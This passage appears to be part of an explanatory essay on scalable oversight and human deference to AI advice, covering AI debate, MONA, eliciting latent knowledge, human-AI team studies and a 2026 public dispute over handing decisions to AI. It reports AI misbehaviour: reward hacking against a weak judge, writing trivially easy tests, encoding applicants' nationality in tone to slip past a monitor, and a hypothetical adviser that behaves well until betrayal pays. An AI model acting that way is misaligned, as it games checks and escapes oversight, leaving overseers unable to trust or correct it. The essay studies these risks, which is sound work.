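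Very weak judges may find an argument between experts too hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement together. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while the two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Neither format helps if both advisers share a blind spot, as several Go programs did, because they won't disagree about it.

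Results with human judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. Debate therefore probably corrected some false beliefs, but the final score could still be luck, since random guessing would average 50%. Groups that combined their answers in a weighted vote improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

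Rhetoric also sways human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so typical tricks may be weaker. They also let only one side use tricks, and in a real debate the two sides' tricks might partly cancel out.

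If developers train an AI on a judge's verdicts, the AI can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers became less accurate, a pattern called *reward hacking*. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

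This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The limit stopped this, but it also left less room for correct but complicated objections.

Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated that when the overseer is 400 Elo points weaker in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% of the time in finding a backdoor hidden in code. Both rates fell further for stronger systems.

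### Learning only what an overseer would approve

Debate lets an AI find any strategy it can and then helps people judge that strategy. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method described by Farquhar and colleagues, instead limits which strategies the AI learns.

In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program through rewards, the program learns to choose actions that maximise

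reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The program can therefore learn an action that looks pointless now but pays off much later. Covering the camera was an action of this kind. Under MONA, the program maximises only

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing its results. Covering the camera brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no good reason for it won't approve it.

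Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a language model that first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. The model received a reward if the tests were correct, and another if the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Someone who checked these tests one by one would have found nothing wrong with them. The model received a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received less reward but wrote better programs, although the feedback on each step was the same.

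In another experiment, a model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether the applicant should get a loan. The researchers invented data in which nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without the nationality.

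MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on the outcome. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the coded tone came back. An overseer is allowed to spend months studying a proposed action, or to ask other AI systems about it, but not to try it and reward the result. The method also can't stop a single action that fools the overseer, such as a flattering answer.

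MONA's main drawback is that the program won't learn good long-term strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues think that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA, and the commentators who took it for a mistake would not have approved it. A program could still become superhuman by finding actions that people can recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of. The drawback should also shrink as people learn, since professionals who have studied with Go programs might now approve a fifth-line shoulder hit like move 37. The researchers intend MONA for much more capable systems, whose harmful plans people might fail to detect. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think the harm these can do is still limited.

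### Getting a system to report what it knows

To plan how to get both blocks into the hole, a more capable network playing the game would have to keep track of where they are, even when the camera shows nothing. People could learn where the blocks are by asking the network, if they could trust its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Christiano and colleagues described the problem in 2021, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the main difficulty by describing two ways a system might answer questions.

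A *direct translator* reports what the network itself represents about the blocks. A *human simulator* reports what it predicts a person watching the camera feed would conclude. Developers can train the system on questions they know the answers to, but both methods give the same answers while the camera has a clear view. They differ only when something obstructs the view, and then people don't know which answer to reward.

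Human mistakes can even favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 training examples and get 20 wrong, a perfect translator would agree with 980 of the labels, while a perfect simulator of those people would agree with all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels would then push the system towards saying what people believe.

There is some evidence that language models have knowledge that their answers don't always express. They can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found directions in their activations that track whether a statement is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using this knowledge by telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator is. Once the model has learned how the answers rewarded by weak and strong evaluators differ, users can ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. The model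 would have to extend the pattern beyond any evaluator used in training, and people would again have no direct way to check whether it had done so.

Researchers can test methods for extracting a model's knowledge by giving the model a secret they already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) did this and found that techniques using only the model's outputs could extract such secrets. But each secret came from a single round of extra training, and a longer conversation might have revealed it anyway. Knowledge acquired over a system's whole training may be harder to extract.

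Even a perfect direct translator would pass on the system's own mistakes, such as KataGo's confidence just before it lost a ring of stones.

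## When should people act on advice they cannot follow?

People often have to accept or reject an AI's advice before anyone has checked it. A doctor with a full waiting room, for example, can't arrange a debate between two AI systems about every scan. Experiments suggest that people contribute least when the AI is better than they are.

### When people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI's help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

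Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat them both, by 0.46 over the people. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. One study used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

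In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision. Someone who accepts the AI's answer does exactly as well as the AI on that question, so the four points lost on hotel reviews must come from people rejecting the AI's right answers (*under-reliance*). Accepting its wrong answers (*over-reliance*) misses chances to do better than the AI, but can't make a person do worse than it.

Overruling a better adviser is usually a mistake. If people's errors about hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in

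(0.73 × 0.45) / (0.73 × 0.45 + 0.27 × 0.55) ≈ 0.69

of their disagreements. To improve on the AI, a person needs some way of recognising the other 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI has got it wrong, which would explain the result with birds.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, human involvement should lower the score in more cases, unless people have become better at judging when to overrule the AI. The scores also don't measure things that may matter more, such as who is responsible for a mistake.

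Chess players have long experimented with teams of people and engines. Garry Kasparov thought that people who handled several engines skilfully could make up for being weaker at chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, finds that the engines partly replace human skill and partly complement it, and warns against calling such teams simply a success or a failure.

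### Explanations that people can check

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, though explanations might be expected to help people tell good advice from bad.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. The paper lists 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification. In 21 of those, the person and the AI working together failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, they could outperform both even without the explanation. In the five tasks where people could use the explanation to check the answer, the person and the AI together outperformed both every time. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed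 checking, and five tasks is a small sample, but there is good reason to expect this pattern.

If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can confirm the answer in seconds. But suppose it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced its answer, which praise the special effects. Even if the highlighting accurately describes the AI's reasoning, the reviewer may have hated the film.

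Small changes to a question can make the answer much harder to check. If a maze has three exits and an AI is used to find the nearest one, drawing the path to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Advice about strategy is often hard to check for the same reason. A chess program can show a line of play in which its move wins, but the opponent may have a better reply that the line leaves out.

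### When the best move is bad advice

Even a correct recommendation can harm someone who then has to continue without the adviser. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using a form of chess in which each side has a strong program and a weak one. Before every move, a coin toss decides which one makes it, and the two can't consult each other. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The strong partner on one side was the engine Leela.

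For the other side, the researchers built strong partners that took Maia's weaknesses into account. The most successful partner considered every possible result of the next two coin tosses, predicted what each player would do, and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's, but in ordinary chess, without partners, the same program scored 14% against Leela.

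The average loss in winning chance per move shows how this happened. The new program's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, although the two partners were identical. The new program therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela did, while its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner, a difference four times as large.

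Part of that gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side rather than from helping a partner. The programs also adapted to a particular kind of weakness. Some that had learned to play with Maia lost when paired with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which makes different mistakes from Maia's.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on people, in 600 games with 20 players. An assistant could occasionally replace a player's move. It used a model trained on 256 million positions from online games to choose the move with the best expected result for that player, rather than the move that would be best if perfect play followed. This helped players of low and medium skill, and for strong players it worked as well as Stockfish's moves.

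A formula from Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, shows why the player's skill matters so much. Suppose the best move in a position is better than the second best by Δ, measured in hundredths of a pawn. Barthelemy estimates the chance that a player finds it as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is about 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. If a plan takes eight half-moves (four by each side) and Δ is 50 at every step, an expert finds the whole sequence with probability 0.993⁸, or about 95%. For a beginner it is 0.622⁸, or about 2%. The formula is pessimistic, because a second-best move often does little harm. But if the plan really does fail after one wrong step, a beginner should prefer almost any simpler plan, even one that an engine rates much lower.

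A superhuman plan can be bad advice for a person who can't make the later decisions it requires. The AI can solve this problem by making all those decisions itself, but then accepting one piece of advice means depending on the AI until the plan is finished. People may reasonably choose a weaker plan that they could continue on their own.

### Reliability or reasons

The case for following advice one can't understand is that people already do it. Most patients can't follow their doctor's reasoning in detail, and they do better by trusting a good doctor than by treating themselves. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended authority on similar grounds. He argued that if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following an authority than by using their own judgement, they should replace that judgement with the authority's instructions instead of weighing the two. The people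 who spotted fake reviews would have scored higher if they had done this.

Many researchers call reliance on AI appropriate if the person accepts the AI's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. By that standard, a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and is unlucky has made a mistake. Fok and Weld argue that reliance should instead be judged by whether the person chose the option they could expect to do better, their own judgment or the AI's. If someone is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

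People can act on advice they don't understand without accepting all of it. Experienced photographers mostly leave the exposure to the camera, but override it in snow because they know it gets the exposure wrong there. They don't have to understand each exposure the camera sets to know when it fails.

The opposing view is that anyone who decides for other people must be able to give reasons for the decision. Michie and Johnston came close to this view when they recommended accepting some loss of performance to get systems whose decisions people can follow and dispute. Rotenberg goes further, appealing to Kant's idea that people should use their own understanding.

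Part of this view is about reliability, because reasons help people find mistakes, and a good enough track record could answer that part. The rest concerns what a decision-maker owes to those affected, which greater accuracy doesn't change. A person who is refused a loan can contest the claim that they missed three payments, but has nothing to contest if the bank says only that its system is usually right. European data protection law recognises something like this interest in being given reasons, in what Fok and Weld describe as a "right to explanation" of automated decisions.

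"The system is usually right" is still a reason of a kind. Whether it is enough depends on what else the decision involves.

### A diagnosis and a battle plan

Suppose an AI finds cancer in a lung scan that looks normal to a radiologist. If the AI has done better than radiologists on similar patients, the radiologist has a good reason to take the finding seriously and can give that reason to the patient. A biopsy may then test the finding directly. Hospitals also see many similar cases, so they can measure how often the AI is right when it disagrees with their doctors.

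An explanation might expose a mistake in an AI's advice. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that justifies a diagnosis of lung cancer by pointing to a mark outside the lung. But the patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist would have to examine the scan again instead of rejecting the diagnosis.

An AI may correctly predict that an operation would add a year to a patient's life, but a record of correct predictions doesn't show whether the patient should accept months of pain for that year. The patient can rely on the AI's prediction and still decide whether to have the operation. That decision also depends on whether the surgeons could deal with complications if the AI stopped working halfway through.

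A military commander has much less evidence to rely on. Kissinger and colleagues imagine an AI that advises a leader to sacrifice some citizens in order to save more. That advice combines a prediction with a judgement about whose lives to risk. Even if the prediction is right, the leader still has to answer to the families of the dead, and citing the AI's calculation doesn't explain why those people were the ones to die.

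The prediction is also harder to trust than a diagnosis, because an enemy may look for situations in which the commander's AI fails, as the attacker did with KataGo. The commander can't try the plan first, and the officers who carry it out have to improvise when communications break down. If they don't know what the plan is meant to achieve, they may be unable to continue it, like Leela's weak partner.

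Refusing the advice is also risky, because the commander's own plan may kill more people. A commander could reasonably use an AI to find supply routes or predict where an attack will come, since officers can check much of this and change plans. But even a high estimate of the AI's reliability doesn't seem enough to justify a sacrifice that nobody can explain, because the estimate would be unreliable and people are entitled to reasons.

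### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 leading AI companies argued publicly about how much people should defer to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. On 25 November Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to such systems. The report relied on unnamed sources and on past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had argued for letting AI make decisions on which people's lives or safety depend. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

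According to Mills, supporters of handing decisions over to an AI compare it to self-driving cars. They think people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they think it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to let an AI prevent disasters if it can do so better than anyone else.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence.

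Anthropic disputed the report. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then replied in a long post, reprinted in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better and faster decisions. He thinks that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he applies the same argument to government by AI.

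Amodei also accused the report of confusing government by AI with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of this automation but wants limits on some of it, including AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He added that rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling similar products. Axios told Newsweek it stood by its reporting.

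Amodei's post shows his stated position but not what his employees think, so it doesn't settle whether Mills described them accurately. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the post consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and the Axios framing uncharitable. He also thinks no company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge of it.

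The comparison with cars gives only limited support for governments acting on AI advice they cannot understand. Cars make millions of similar journeys, so people can measure how well they perform, and everyone agrees that they should avoid crashes. Governments make far fewer comparable decisions, and citizens disagree about what their government should be trying to achieve.

But delegating tasks to an AI can be hard to distinguish from letting it govern. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a child king who lets a trusted vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. A parliament that approved every AI recommendation because no member could assess it would be in a similar position, even if it had never voted to give up power.

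Competition could have the same result. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives his own views in the company's essay *The Silent Consensus*. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to give up control, and if owners do this everywhere, people lose control of the economy.

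OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI gets ahead of people. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what they want it to want, if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The company proposes capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing sufficient safeguards. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the system.

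Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people should govern, while selling systems that do more and more of the work. Anthropic reported in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The companies' statements do not specify how many decisions people can hand over before human control becomes merely formal.

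### What makes deference reasonable

Suppose that, compared with what people would otherwise do, following a piece of advice gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, following it pays on average when

p > L / (G + L)

Advice has to be right more than half the time to be worth acting on when the possible gain and loss are equal, and more than 99% of the time when the loss is 99 times the gain.

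High stakes alone don't change the answer, because doubling both G and L leaves the threshold unchanged. A patient with a fatal illness may be wise to try a treatment that nobody understands. High stakes do justify more effort to determine p, and more caution if that effort fails.

*Reversibility* lowers the threshold. If people can undo 90% of a loss of 99, L falls to 9.9, and with a gain of 1 the advice has to be right only about 91% of the time. But reversibility is of little use without *feedback*, because people must notice the mistake in time to undo it. A hospital that tries an AI's new staff rota for a week can see whether it works and go back to the old one if it doesn't. A government that starts a war on an AI's advice may be unable to tell in time that the advice was wrong, or to undo the damage.

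People can also learn p from feedback on many similar cases if the adviser's aims stay the same. In the first of Zane's chess games, one of the lying advisers planned to give good advice until a betrayal would matter. An AI with unknown aims might likewise give good advice on thousands of small decisions because it had nothing to gain from giving bad advice. Its record would then be most misleading about the decisions with the largest L. Human experts can deceive people too, but patients know a good deal about what doctors want and what happens to doctors who betray their patients. Amodei himself warns that people may not be able to trust an AI's work on making AI safe.

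People who don't know an AI's aims can still use its advice where they can check the result and stop. They should be more hesitant to hand over a decision they can't take back, even if the AI has a good record on tasks they could check. They also need to remain able to stop, which could gradually become harder. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux worries that people could give up their power to shape the future without any clear moment when they did so. A hospital could guard against becoming dependent on an AI by having its radiologists read some scans without it, so that they could still do the work if they had to switch it off.
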